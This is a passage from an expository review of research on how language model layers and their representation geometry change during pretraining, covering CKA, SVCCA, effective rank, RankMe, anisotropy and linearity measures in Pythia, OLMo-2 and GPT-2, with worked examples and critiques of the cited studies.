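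The weights also contain a trace of the training procedure. In GPT-2, which accepts at most 1,024 tokens, the embedding of the last position has unusually low variance and yields position scores close to zero. Tests on sentences of normal length would not have revealed this. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that the embedding stayed undertrained because the model never had to predict a token after the last position.

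The analysis explains how first-layer heads can find the fragments of a word, but not how the model avoids merging tokens that are already whole words. It also depends on details of GPT-2. Newer models such as Llama 3 have no bias terms in these operations, so b and its two terms disappear, and many encode position by rotation instead of adding a learned vector. The restriction to the first layer is harder to overcome. A researcher can list every possible input to the first layer in advance, since each is one of 50,257 tokens in one of 1,024 positions. From the second layer on, the input depends on the preceding text, so a weights-only method has to assume some simplified input, such as the bare embedding used as input to a deep MLP in the jet paths.

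## Which layers settle first, and which keep changing?

Earlier work on image classifiers and recurrent networks suggested that layers would settle in order, starting nearest the input. This is intuitive because a layer can hardly finish learning while the layers before it are still changing. Checkpoints of transformer language models partly confirm this pattern, but the order depends on whether researchers compare what each layer adds to the residual stream, the shape of the stream, or the weights.

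### Bottom-up convergence before transformers

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared the layers of image classifiers during training with the same layers at the end. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, takes two sets of activations from the same inputs. It keeps the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variance in each set and discards the rest, which the researchers regard as mostly noise. It then looks for pairs of directions, one from each set, that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations ρ_i over the c pairs:

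```
SVCCA = (1/c) Σ ρ_i
```

SVCCA can stay high through changes that lower CKA. Suppose one layer represents four inputs as the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a second layer represents them with the first coordinate tripled and the second unchanged. The two sets of points still correlate perfectly, so SVCCA is 1, but CKA is about 0.78. A layer that is only rescaling its directions therefore counts as settled under SVCCA but not under CKA.

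Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Similarity scores showed that in both networks, layers closer to the input broadly reached their final representations first, except for the very top layers. The researchers then tested Freeze Training, which stops updating layer k of n once a fraction k/n of the training time has passed. It saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. This is better evidence than the similarity scores alone, because it shows that the upper layers could finish learning after the lower layers had stopped changing.

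*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) extends the result to LSTM language models, which process text one token at a time and carry a state forward. On two standard text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, the lower layers again reached their final representations first. The study replaces the plain average of the correlations with a weighted one that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's output. If two directions have correlations of 0.95 and 0.05 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.5 and the weighted average is 0.86. In a deeper LSTM, switching to the plain average noticeably changed the convergence pattern, so the apparent order of the layers depends partly on the choice of average.

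### What Pythia's layers write

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) looked for the same order in transformers. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on deduplicated text. At each checkpoint, they ran the last batch of training data through the model and recorded what each attention block and MLP added to the residual stream. They then used CKA to compare each component's output with its output at the last checkpoint, step 143,000.

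At every model size, earlier layers approached their final state faster than later ones. Larger models converged sooner on average because more of their later layers converged early. After 20 per cent of training, the average CKA in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention, and nearly all its layers resembled their final state. In the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, the average was around 0.5 and progress was less steady. Most layers of the 160-million-parameter model remained different from their final state for most of training.

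The paper's abstract states that nearly all layers in larger models "stabilise" within the first 20 per cent of training. This slightly overstates the result, because an average CKA of 0.7 or 0.8 still allows considerable change. The timing is also approximate, because the researchers measured only every 10,000 steps after step 3,000, and the 20 per cent mark, at step 28,600, falls between two measurements.

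Upper layers could settle later for two reasons. Their weights may take longer to learn, or their weights may be nearly final while their writes still change because their input does. CKA between writes can't distinguish these explanations, since each write depends on all the layers below it.

### Effective rank and the speed of convergence

To investigate why small models lag, Diehl Martinez and colleagues took the matrix with which each block writes to the residual stream. They divided its effective rank by the number of hidden dimensions H, which allows comparisons between models of different widths:

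```
proportional effective rank = effective rank / H
```

A matrix with an effective rank of 486 out of 512 available dimensions has a ratio of about 0.95. This ratio stabilised early in all layers of the larger models but kept falling in the smaller ones, especially in the later layers, which are also the layers that converge late. The researchers also calculated this ratio for the gradients, which determine how training updates the weights. The gradients of larger models generally spanned a larger share of the available dimensions.

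They then tested the association by classifying each layer with yes-or-no criteria. A layer counted as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10 per cent of training. Its weights counted as high-rank if their ratio was at least 0.95 at the end of training, and its gradients did if their ratio was at least 90 per cent of the highest in the model. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient between early convergence and high rank, which is 1 if the two agree for every layer and 0 if they are unrelated.

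| Rank of | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| MLP weights | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Attention gradients | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| MLP gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The association is strong for attention weights at every model size, although the coefficient for the smallest model is based on only six layers. For MLP weights, it is strong only in the smallest model. Diehl Martinez and colleagues suggest this is because the MLPs of all the larger models have a high rank throughout training, and a threshold that nearly every layer passes can't distinguish fast layers from slow ones.

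The attention result doesn't establish that a higher rank speeds up convergence. In small models, both rank and convergence speed tend to fall with depth, and any two properties that do so will correlate across layers. The researchers describe the relationship as purely correlational and propose raising the rank directly to test whether it speeds up convergence.

### Why similarity to the final checkpoint has to rise

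Like the hit ratio for jet bi-grams, these CKA curves compare each checkpoint with the end of the same run, so they must reach 1 at the last step. A simple case shows how quickly such a curve can rise without any learning. Suppose that a weight vector w starts at zero and takes T random steps of equal size in a space with very many dimensions. The steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the position after t steps has only those t steps in common with the final position, and

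```
cosine(w_t, w_T) ≈ √(t / T)
```

The cosine similarity between a random walk's current and final positions, measured from its start, is already 0.45 after 20 per cent of the steps and 0.71 after half of them, although the walk isn't heading towards any particular point. If the steps shrink towards the end, as they do under a decaying learning rate, the similarity rises even sooner. These values don't apply to CKA, which compares how layers arrange inputs rather than comparing their weights. The endpoint is also arbitrary. If the Pythia runs had stopped at step 70,000, every layer would have counted as fully converged at that step.

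The differences between layers are more informative, because all the curves end at 1 at the same step. But comparing how soon two curves rise is meaningful only if they start from a similar level, and they may not. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models in pairs on 800 problems. The models had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights, while the trained versions had only 0.612. A high CKA can therefore come largely from the architecture, and a layer whose random starting weights preserve the arrangement of its inputs could have a high CKA before it has learned anything.

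Comparing the model with a separately trained network avoids the problem, because the method doesn't force their similarity to rise or fall. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) compared a recurrent language model with taggers, networks that label words. Over training, the model's recurrent layers became more similar to those of a tagger, but its embedding layer became less similar. Comparisons of this kind also showed that the model learned parts of speech before topics.

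### Middle layers change shape the most

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia from step 1 to step 143,000, using text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They calculated several properties of each layer's states separately at each checkpoint, so their curves don't have to approach any particular value.

Prompt entropy describes how widely the tokens of one text spread over the available directions. Put their states in a matrix Z, with one row per token, and divide each eigenvalue of ZZᵀ by the sum of the eigenvalues to get shares p_i. Then

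```
prompt entropy = - Σ p_i ln p_i
```

The measure is ln 4, or about 1.39, for four tokens whose states have equal length and point in mutually perpendicular directions, and 0 for four tokens with identical states. Because the eigenvalues are the squared singular values of Z, the measure is the logarithm of the effective rank computed from squared singular values.

Curvature measures how sharply a path through the states of successive tokens turns. If v_k is the step from the state of token k to the state of token k + 1, curvature is the average angle between v_k and v_(k+1). A straight path has a curvature of 0 degrees, and a path that makes a right-angled turn at every token has a curvature of 90 degrees.

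LiDAR, a score based on linear discriminant analysis, measures how robust a layer is to small changes in the text. The researchers make altered copies of each prompt, for example by swapping characters, and compare the spread between prompts with the spread among copies of the same prompt. A high score means the copies of a prompt lie close together and far from copies of other prompts.

During training, prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers, and the token paths there became smoother. LiDAR scores were lowest in the same layers. The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. Skean and colleagues connect this stability to detokenization, because layers that mainly turn raw tokens into basic units may have little left to learn once they can do so. This is plausible, but early stability would also fit any other role that a layer can learn quickly.

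The low LiDAR scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of these changes as improvements in representation quality. Low scores mean that the middle layers separate different prompts less cleanly from altered copies of the same prompt. Since LiDAR draws on the idea of effective rank, the scores may partly reflect the same compression that prompt entropy measures.

### How both findings can be right

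The two studies of Pythia agree about the early layers but appear to disagree about the rest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that the last layers lag, while Skean and colleagues found that the middle layers change most. One reason is that Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured what each block adds to the residual stream, while Skean and colleagues measured the stream itself, which also contains everything that the layers below have written. Skean and colleagues also found that entropy depends on where inside a layer they measured it. The outputs of attention and the MLP often showed only mild compression, and the marked drop in entropy appeared after the layer had added these outputs to the stream.

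Entropy also differs from CKA in that it does not depend on which token has which state. If training shuffled the states among the tokens, entropy would stay the same, but CKA between the old and new arrangements could fall almost to zero. A late layer can therefore have stable entropy while its writes are still changing.

The opposite can happen in a middle layer. Suppose the states, centred on zero, have a variance of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of ten others, and training later removes those ten. Entropy falls from 1.84 to 0, but the CKA between the two stages is still 0.95 because the largest direction dominates the score. By CKA, the layer would therefore look close to its final state even before it lost ten of its eleven directions.

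The layer that changes most during training is not necessarily the last to settle. One layer can change a great deal early and then stop, while another changes only slightly but continues to the end. The analysis in *Layer by Layer* starts at step 1, so its total for the middle layers includes the large changes at the beginning of training.

*Logic Before Language* uses CKA to measure the similarity between different layers of the same checkpoint. At early checkpoints, many pairs of layers are highly similar. At later checkpoints, most pairs are less similar, and distinct blocks of similar layers appear. Part of the initial similarity is probably trivial, because a layer with small random weights barely changes the residual stream.

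### Weight distributions and norms

Researchers can also compare a layer's weights directly, without influence from the layers below. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training*, a blog post from an AI safety company, covers five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so it can't show the order of events within the first 1,000.

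The weights started with a Gaussian distribution. In the MLPs, the distribution shifted within the first few thousand steps towards a logistic one, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and it appeared stable by step 20,000. The query, key and value matrices, which attention uses to decide where to take information from and what to take, shifted similarly but fairly suddenly at about step 20,000. The attention output matrices stayed mostly Gaussian throughout. Different parts of the same layer can therefore settle at different times.

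The norm of a matrix, which measures the overall size of its entries, varies more clearly with depth. At all model sizes, the norms of the attention query, key and value matrices appeared to grow much larger in the final layers than in earlier ones. MLP norms rose rapidly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000 and then declined, although in the 1.4-billion-parameter model they came closer to levelling off. Conjecture suspects that weight decay caused the decline. Such a decline is compatible with early convergence of the writes, because if every entry of an MLP's output matrix shrinks by a tenth, its write also shrinks by a tenth and CKA stays at 1.

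The first layer is an outlier, as its MLP's input matrix moved much less from its starting values than those of other layers. In Pythia, attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP receives bare token embeddings, and Conjecture regards this MLP as an extension of the embedding matrix. The embeddings also developed a stable structure early. Similarities among tokens for single characters, such as digits or letters, formed very quickly and then changed only slowly.

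Under a stricter test, the weights settle much later. For each MLP, and for the matrices that attention heads use to pass information on, the researchers took the 30 strongest singular directions and listed the 20 tokens most associated with each. They then counted exact matches with the lists at the final checkpoint. The number of matches grew roughly exponentially, with most of the increase very late in training. Early directions were uninterpretable, and even after interpretable ones formed, their meanings slowly drifted.

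This could mean that layers keep reorganising in detail long after their writes begin to resemble their final state, but singular directions are an unreliable basis for comparison. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate their directions substantially while barely affecting what the matrix does. The lists can also change because the unembedding changes. Conjecture acknowledges that singular directions may not be a good benchmark.

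### Attention matrices from one checkpoint to the next

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a 12-layer model with Meta's OPT-125M architecture on 100 million words and tracked the norms of the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer. The norms were nearly identical across layers before step 4,000 and began to diverge between steps 4,000 and 6,000. They grew most in later layers, particularly in the query and key matrices, while some lower layers remained relatively stable. Pythia's final layers also have larger norms.

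The step numbers are not comparable, however. At about 33,000 tokens per step, the last checkpoint (step 30,800) comes after roughly 1 billion tokens, which Pythia passes before step 500.

The norms diverge at about the time the model's preferences on a grammar benchmark take shape. The benchmark has 67 categories of sentence pairs, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. In 24 categories, the model came to favour the ungrammatical sentences early and continued to do so on average. Manna and colleagues see this period as a critical phase in which the network organises itself. The timing suggests, but doesn't establish, that the changes in the attention matrices produced the preferences.

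They also computed the cosine similarity between each matrix and its version at the previous checkpoint, which doesn't require comparing it with the end of the run. The similarities ranged from 0.94 to 1. They were extremely close to 1 before step 10,000, then fell by different amounts in different layers and later rose again. Cosine similarity doesn't measure magnitude, so the norms could already be diverging while the similarities were still near 1.

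Manna and colleagues interpret the three phases as small early updates, specialisation and stabilisation. The first phase may be partly an artefact, because the early checkpoints are closer together and the matrices have less time to change between them. The listed warm-up of 32,000 steps is also longer than the run, which would make the earliest updates the smallest. The later rise is more convincing because it occurs despite wider gaps between checkpoints. However, larger weights rotate less under an update of a given size.

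Effective rank fell in all layers and all four matrices, from about 590 to between 550 and 575. It is defined here as the number of singular values needed to account for 99 per cent of the sum of their squares. The Pythia results use an entropy-based definition, so only the direction of change is comparable. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give 3 by the first definition but about 1.9 by the second. Effective rank also fell in small Pythia models, but mainly in the later layers, whereas here the decline was uniform across layers.

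### Layers and checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B

In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) used a method from topology to study the 16-layer, 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They collected 358 example uses of words from WordNet, a lexical database, and treated the model's representation of each word in context as a point. They then tracked how the points join into clusters as they increased the distance at which two points count as connected. Two layers or checkpoints count as similar if their points join up in a similar way, even if the points lie in different places.

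In the finished model, this structure changes sharply over the early layers and then smoothly approaches that of the last layer. To study training, Ashoff and Rodu compared 15 checkpoints from the main pretraining stage with the untrained model. They found a general trend, but the results were inconsistent from one checkpoint to the next. The structure converged during the mid-training stage that followed, as the developers lowered the learning rate to zero. This is unsurprising, because lowering the learning rate to zero shrinks the model's updates until it stops changing.

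When a model is compared with its untrained version, the difference must start at zero. Nothing forces it to grow steadily after that, so the irregular results during pretraining suggest that the overall arrangement of word meanings doesn't develop along a smooth path. But Ashoff and Rodu analysed depth and training time separately. The sharp change across the early layers comes from a single finished model, so it doesn't show whether those layers settled before or after the others.

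### A settled layer need not have a settled function

Similarity scores can register changes that don't affect what a network does, so a layer can appear unfinished when its function is complete. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* reports that many of the correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing well after the network's performance had converged. Directions that stabilised early stayed stable, and the paper concludes that the ones that kept varying are probably noise that the network doesn't need.

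A layer's function can also change while its CKA score stays almost the same. CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the inputs vary most, so ten small directions could disappear in the example above and still leave a score of 0.95. If later layers used one of those directions to track whether a quotation was still open, losing it would matter a great deal. The Pythia curves also come from a single batch of training data, so a change in how a layer processes a rare programming language would barely affect them if the batch contained little of that language.

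Because CKA ignores rotation, it would also miss a change in which all of a layer's writes rotated together and the later layers adapted to the rotation. It can't detect when later layers start to depend more on writes that haven't changed, either. Detecting such changes requires intervening on the model at successive checkpoints, such as by removing the layer and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

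## How does the geometry of each layer's representations change?

CKA and SVCCA measure how far a layer is from some reference point, but not what has changed. To describe the change, researchers treat a layer's states for many inputs as a cloud of points and measure its shape, such as the number of directions along which it spreads. Two studies tracked this shape through pretraining and found that the cloud expands early and contracts later. But researchers disagree about which layers become most concentrated, and some of their measures describe different clouds.

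### What the shape of a cloud can show

The shape of a layer's representations affects computation because every later operation applies a matrix to the residual stream. If the final states for all inputs lay along a single line, then, ignoring the final normalisation, every logit would be a constant plus a multiple of the position along that line. The model could shift probability from one group of tokens to another, but it could not vary topic and part of speech independently. Representations that spread over more directions allow more independent variation. If they spread over fewer, the model may have lost detail, though not necessarily detail that it needs.

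The shape doesn't show what any direction represents or which input has which state. Like CKA, shape measures ignore rotation and give the most weight to directions with large variance.

Compression, measured as low entropy, is not a reliable sign of the quality of a layer's representations. Skean and colleagues had linked the low-entropy middle layers to the strongest representations, but *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that layers capture meaning poorly near the point of lowest entropy and as entropy begins to rise again. The states in these layers also depend most on the particular words in the text.

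### RankMe, αReQ and three phases of pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measure the spread of a model's representations in two ways. They run many texts through a checkpoint, take the last layer's state at the last token of each text, and subtract the mean. The eigenvalues σ_i of the covariance matrix give the variance along each principal direction, from largest to smallest. One measure, RankMe, is the effective rank computed from these variances, in the version that squares the singular values.

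The other measure, αReQ, describes how quickly the variances shrink. It is the exponent α that best fits

```
σ_i ∝ i^(-α)
```

With four directions and an α of 0, the variances are equal and RankMe is 4. With an α of 1, the variances are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and RankMe is about 3.5. With an α of 2, RankMe drops to about 2.4. A higher αReQ therefore goes with a lower RankMe, but αReQ doesn't depend on the model's width.

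Li and colleagues applied both measures to OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints, using 15,000 sequences of web text. In both families, RankMe first drops sharply as the states collapse onto a few dominant directions. It then rises to two or three times its previous level, and later falls as variance concentrates in the dominant directions and the others contract. The training loss does not reflect these reversals, since it decreases almost steadily throughout. The pattern also appears in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, and OLMo-2 7B may go through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

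The paper calls the three phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking", though "collapse", "expansion" and "compression" are less ambiguous. The collapse in geometry coincides with the learning-rate warm-up in these runs, but that doesn't establish that the schedule causes it. Li and colleagues also use "warmup" for the opening phase of a small linear model whose update equations contain no learning-rate schedule. "Entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking" are also only descriptions, since the training objective rewards correct predictions and has no term for entropy or compression.

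### Do intermediate layers follow the last one?

Li and colleagues repeated the measurements at intermediate layers and reported the same three phases throughout the network. They take this as a reason to track only the last layer. The result is evidence that the phases occur in the same order across layers, but layers could still change by different amounts or reach their turning points at different steps. Part of the last layer's change may also come from changes in the unembedding, which acts directly on that layer's output.

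The result is compatible with the finding by Skean and colleagues that prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, because a layer can make the token states within each text more similar while making those of different texts less similar. Prompt entropy, like the curvature of token paths, describes the tokens within one text, whereas RankMe compares the last tokens of different texts. If all the tokens of a text had the same state, but each text had a different one, prompt entropy would be 0 and RankMe could still be high.

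### What links the phases to behaviour

The evidence for the collapse phase consists of sample outputs. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B produces repetitive text unrelated to its context, while a checkpoint from step 920,000 produces coherent text. This is consistent with early representations that vary along few directions, but a model so early in training would probably write badly whatever the geometry of its representations.

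To study the expansion phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters to an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training corpus and predicts the next token from what followed it there. On factual questions from TriviaQA, 72 per cent of these stretches were at most four tokens long. The rank correlation between Pythia's probabilities and the ∞-gram model's therefore mostly measures how well Pythia has learned short word sequences. This correlation rose during the expansion phase, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

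Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time this correlation levelled off, and most of the improvement came during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. In the version published at NeurIPS, Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because TriviaQA depends on longer context and SciQ doesn't.

Li and colleagues also report that SciQ accuracy and RankMe are negatively correlated across checkpoints in six models, with coefficients ranging from −0.62 to −0.89. These coefficients are weaker evidence of a relationship than they seem. Accuracy also improves during the expansion, when RankMe is rising, so the correlation must be positive then. The overall coefficient probably reflects a long period in which accuracy drifts up while RankMe drifts down. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

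Li and colleagues tested more directly what the directions do in finished models. They either kept only the directions with the most variance in the last layer or removed them, then measured SciQ accuracy again. Guessing among the four options would give an accuracy of 0.25.

| Model | Original | Only top 10 kept | Top 10 removed | Only top 50 kept | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.849 | 0.318 | 0.835 |
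| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.893 | 0.327 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.966 | 0.308 | 0.970 |

Li and colleagues conclude that information is spread across the spectrum, so a measure should include all of the spectrum. The results also make RankMe harder to interpret, because the top directions influence it most, yet removing them does not clearly reduce the model's accuracy on this task. If training enlarged one of these directions without changing anything else, RankMe would fall, even though the model would have lost nothing it uses to answer the questions.

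### Anisotropy and intrinsic dimension

Anisotropy is unevenness in how a cloud spreads. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, define it as the share of variance along the single largest direction, where s_i are the singular values of the centred states:

```
anisotropy = s_1² / Σ s_i²
```

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give 64/66, or about 0.97. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to move around within the cloud locally, even if the cloud curves through many more dimensions. The estimator uses the distances r_1 and r_2 from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In a d-dimensional cloud with locally even density,

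```
share of points with r_2 / r_1 > μ  =  μ^(-d)
```

For half of all points on a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest. This is true for a quarter of points on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting the dimension d to the observed ratios of these two distances gives the estimate.

Points spaced evenly around a circle show how the measures differ. Their variance is equal in two directions, so anisotropy is 0.5 and RankMe is 2, but the intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single angle locates each point.

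Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the anisotropy of models' hidden states on Wikipedia text. In decoders, the type of transformer that predicts the next token, anisotropy followed a bell-shaped curve across the layers, with its peak in the middle. In encoders such as BERT, which read a text in both directions, it was more uniform across layers. Across training checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B and the multilingual Bloom-3B, anisotropy grew and then stabilised.

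Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, rose sharply at first and later declined, on average over all layers, in Pythia-2.8B, TinyLlama-1.1B and four sizes of Bloom. The learning-rate warm-up of these models lasted between 375 million and 4 billion tokens. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no correlation between the warm-up's length and the rise or fall, which makes the learning-rate schedule a less likely cause. They note that datasets and training settings may also influence the pattern. The average doesn't show whether all layers began to decline at the same time.

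Studies of fully trained models show how intrinsic dimension varies by layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that it rises over the early layers and falls towards the last. It peaks at about 19 to 22 in all six models tested, or 1 to 3 per cent of their width. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. It also finds that better-performing Llama models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer, but calls this a weak proxy for generalisation.

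### A reassessment with different results by layer

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, measured the first, a middle and the last layer of two decoders during training. They used MLP activations instead of the residual stream, and first decomposed these activations into a limited set of directions they call concepts. Each cell below compares the earliest group of checkpoints with the latest. These groups are steps 10,000–22,000 and 126,000–138,000 for Pythia-410M, and steps 160,000–640,000 and 2.08–2.56 million for Hugging Face's SmolLM2-360M.

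| Model | Layer | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension | Components for 70% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | First | 141.5 → 128.0 | 52.2 → 44.9 | 88 → 96 |
| Pythia-410M | Middle | 261.4 → 204.4 | 76.5 → 68.0 | over 100 |
| Pythia-410M | Last | 4.4 → 2.2 | 16.1 → 11.6 | 1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | First | 119.2 → 87.6 | 46.8 → 43.7 | 49 → 53 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Middle | 235.4 → 213.8 | 73.4 → 63.8 | over 100 |
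| SmolLM2-360M | Last | 30.5 → 1.9 | 30.4 → 15.3 | 1 |

Effective rank and intrinsic dimension are lower at the end of pretraining in all six rows, which agrees with the late decline that Razzhigaev and colleagues found. They also found that variance was most concentrated in the middle layers, but in both decoders here the middle layer is the least concentrated. The last layer is by far the most concentrated, with at least 70 per cent of its variance in a single direction.

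The difference may come from what the researchers measured, since MLP activations can have a very different shape from the residual stream. The model family may also matter. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which counts the principal components needed to explain a given share of variance, finds similar compression patterns in BERT, Gemma and Llama, but the opposite trend in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. The profile may therefore not be bell-shaped for every decoder or every measure.

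In the first and middle layers of the decoders, effective rank is well above intrinsic dimension, as Bernas and colleagues expected. They describe their results this way, but at the end of training the decoders' last layers have an effective rank of about 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 12 to 15. One direction dominates the variance in those last layers, while neighbouring points still differ along many smaller ones. In the first layer, effective rank falls while the number of components needed for 70 per cent of the variance rises, so two measures of spread can change in opposite ways for the same activations.

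In the paper's main experiment, the researchers took ten models and found, for each, the directions along which activations from the first 30 per cent of training varied most. They then compared the gradient along these directions with the gradient along an equal number of perpendicular ones. At the input to OLMo-1B's middle layer, the high-variance directions received about 59 times as much gradient energy as the perpendicular ones early in training, and about 22 times as much in the last 30 per cent. Bernas and colleagues infer that training establishes anisotropy mainly in the early phase and then preserves it, which fits the earlier finding that anisotropy grows and then plateaus.

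The large ratios are partly expected, because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products between activations and error signals, so directions in which activations vary more tend to receive more gradient anyway. Part of the later weakening could be because the researchers kept the early directions fixed while the activations moved away from them.

### Linearity between adjacent layers

The measures so far describe one layer's cloud at a time. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, instead measured how closely a single matrix can turn the states before a layer into the states after it. With X and Y for these two sets of states, centred and scaled so that the squared entries of each add up to 1, the score is

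```
linearity = 1 - min_A ||XA - Y||²
```

A score of 1 means one matrix A reproduces the layer's effect on every input. All the fully trained decoders tested scored close to 1. Subtracting each layer's input and scoring only what the layer added gave much lower scores.

A small example shows why. Take four states, (10, 10), (10, −10), (−10, 10) and (−10, −10), and a layer that writes (1, 0) if the two signs agree and (−1, 0) if they differ. No matrix can reproduce any part of this rule, so the linearity of the write alone is 0. After the layer adds its write to the stream, the states are (11, 10), (9, −10), (−11, 10) and (−9, −10). The best matrix simply copies the input and misses only the writes, whose squared entries add up to 4 out of a total of 804. The score is

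```
1 - 4/804 = 0.995
```

The layer looks almost perfectly linear even though everything it adds to the residual stream is nonlinear. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore attribute the high linearity scores partly to how little each layer adds.

During pretraining, the linearity of the residual stream, averaged across layers, gradually fell in every model examined. The layers' operations may have become less linear, but the score would also fall if their writes grew relative to the residual stream. In the example, reducing the input entries from 10 to 5 would lower the score to 0.980, even though the layer follows the same rule. Measuring the relative size of the writes at each checkpoint would help distinguish the two explanations.

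In fine-tuning, linearity rose for all seven models on all four tasks, by 0.004 to 0.382. The paper contrasts this with the decline in pretraining, but the fine-tuning scores exclude the residual term and the pretraining scores include it. The results don't establish that fine-tuning reverses the decline, because what a layer adds to the residual stream could become more linear while the stream as a whole became less so.

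In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP at a time in finished models with the linear map that best fits its output, then measured the resulting rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Layer numbers start at zero. Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models.

| Model | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
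| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | layer 8: 1.6% | layer 23: 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | layer 5: 0.4% | layer 31: 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | layer 5: 8.6% | layer 2: 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | layer 12: 3.1% | layer 6: 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B (16 layers) | layer 6: 7.4% | layer 2: 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B (32 layers) | layer 10: 1.9% | layer 0: 513.2% |

In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any single MLP from layer 7 to layer 15 reduces performance by less than 4 per cent, while replacing one in the layers at either end reduces it more. In GPT-2 Large, replacing even the first layer's MLP reduces performance by only 1.8 per cent. The contrast between middle and outer layers therefore depends on the architecture.

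This test fits the MLP's own output, so adding the residual stream can't inflate the fit. But if that output is small, even a poor copy may barely change the stream, as Balogh acknowledges. Replacing an MLP can therefore hurt performance very little either because the MLP is nearly linear or because the model hardly needs it. Comparing this effect with that of deleting the MLP would help to distinguish the two. All six models are fully trained, so the results also don't show whether the middle MLPs became nearly linear during training or were so from the start.

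### Which measures agree on the timing

The clearest agreement is between RankMe and intrinsic dimension, which both rise and later fall in studies that include Pythia-2.8B. They agree only on the order of these phases, because RankMe is measured at the last layer and intrinsic dimension is averaged over all layers, so the two may peak at different steps. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe a sharp initial rise in intrinsic dimension with no collapse before it. Averaging over layers may hide a collapse, or the nearest-neighbour estimate may change little when one direction dominates. The Pythia-410M results from Bernas and colleagues are compatible with late compression, but they start at step 10,000, so they can't show when the earlier phases began or ended.

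Anisotropy doesn't follow the same phases, and it can rise while RankMe rises. Suppose two directions each have half the variance, so anisotropy is 0.5 and RankMe is 2. If one direction later has 60 per cent of the variance and forty others have 1 per cent each, anisotropy has risen to 0.6 and RankMe to about 8.6. Steady growth in anisotropy is therefore compatible with an expansion phase, but doesn't show when that phase occurs.

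The linearity score can't show when the representations expand or compress during pretraining either. The score is 1 whenever a single matrix A describes the change, whether A stretches the cloud of representations or flattens it onto a line.

After pretraining, the measures can appear to contradict each other. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on example responses and on human preferences raised RankMe, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. *Less is More* (2025) reports that fine-tuning lowered the average local intrinsic dimension at every layer, most clearly in the intermediate and last ones. But that study measured the model's states on the fine-tuning data, while Li and colleagues used general web text. Fine-tuning could simplify how a model represents the examples it trained on and still spread its representations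 of other texts over more directions.

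## When do layers begin to carry the model's prediction?

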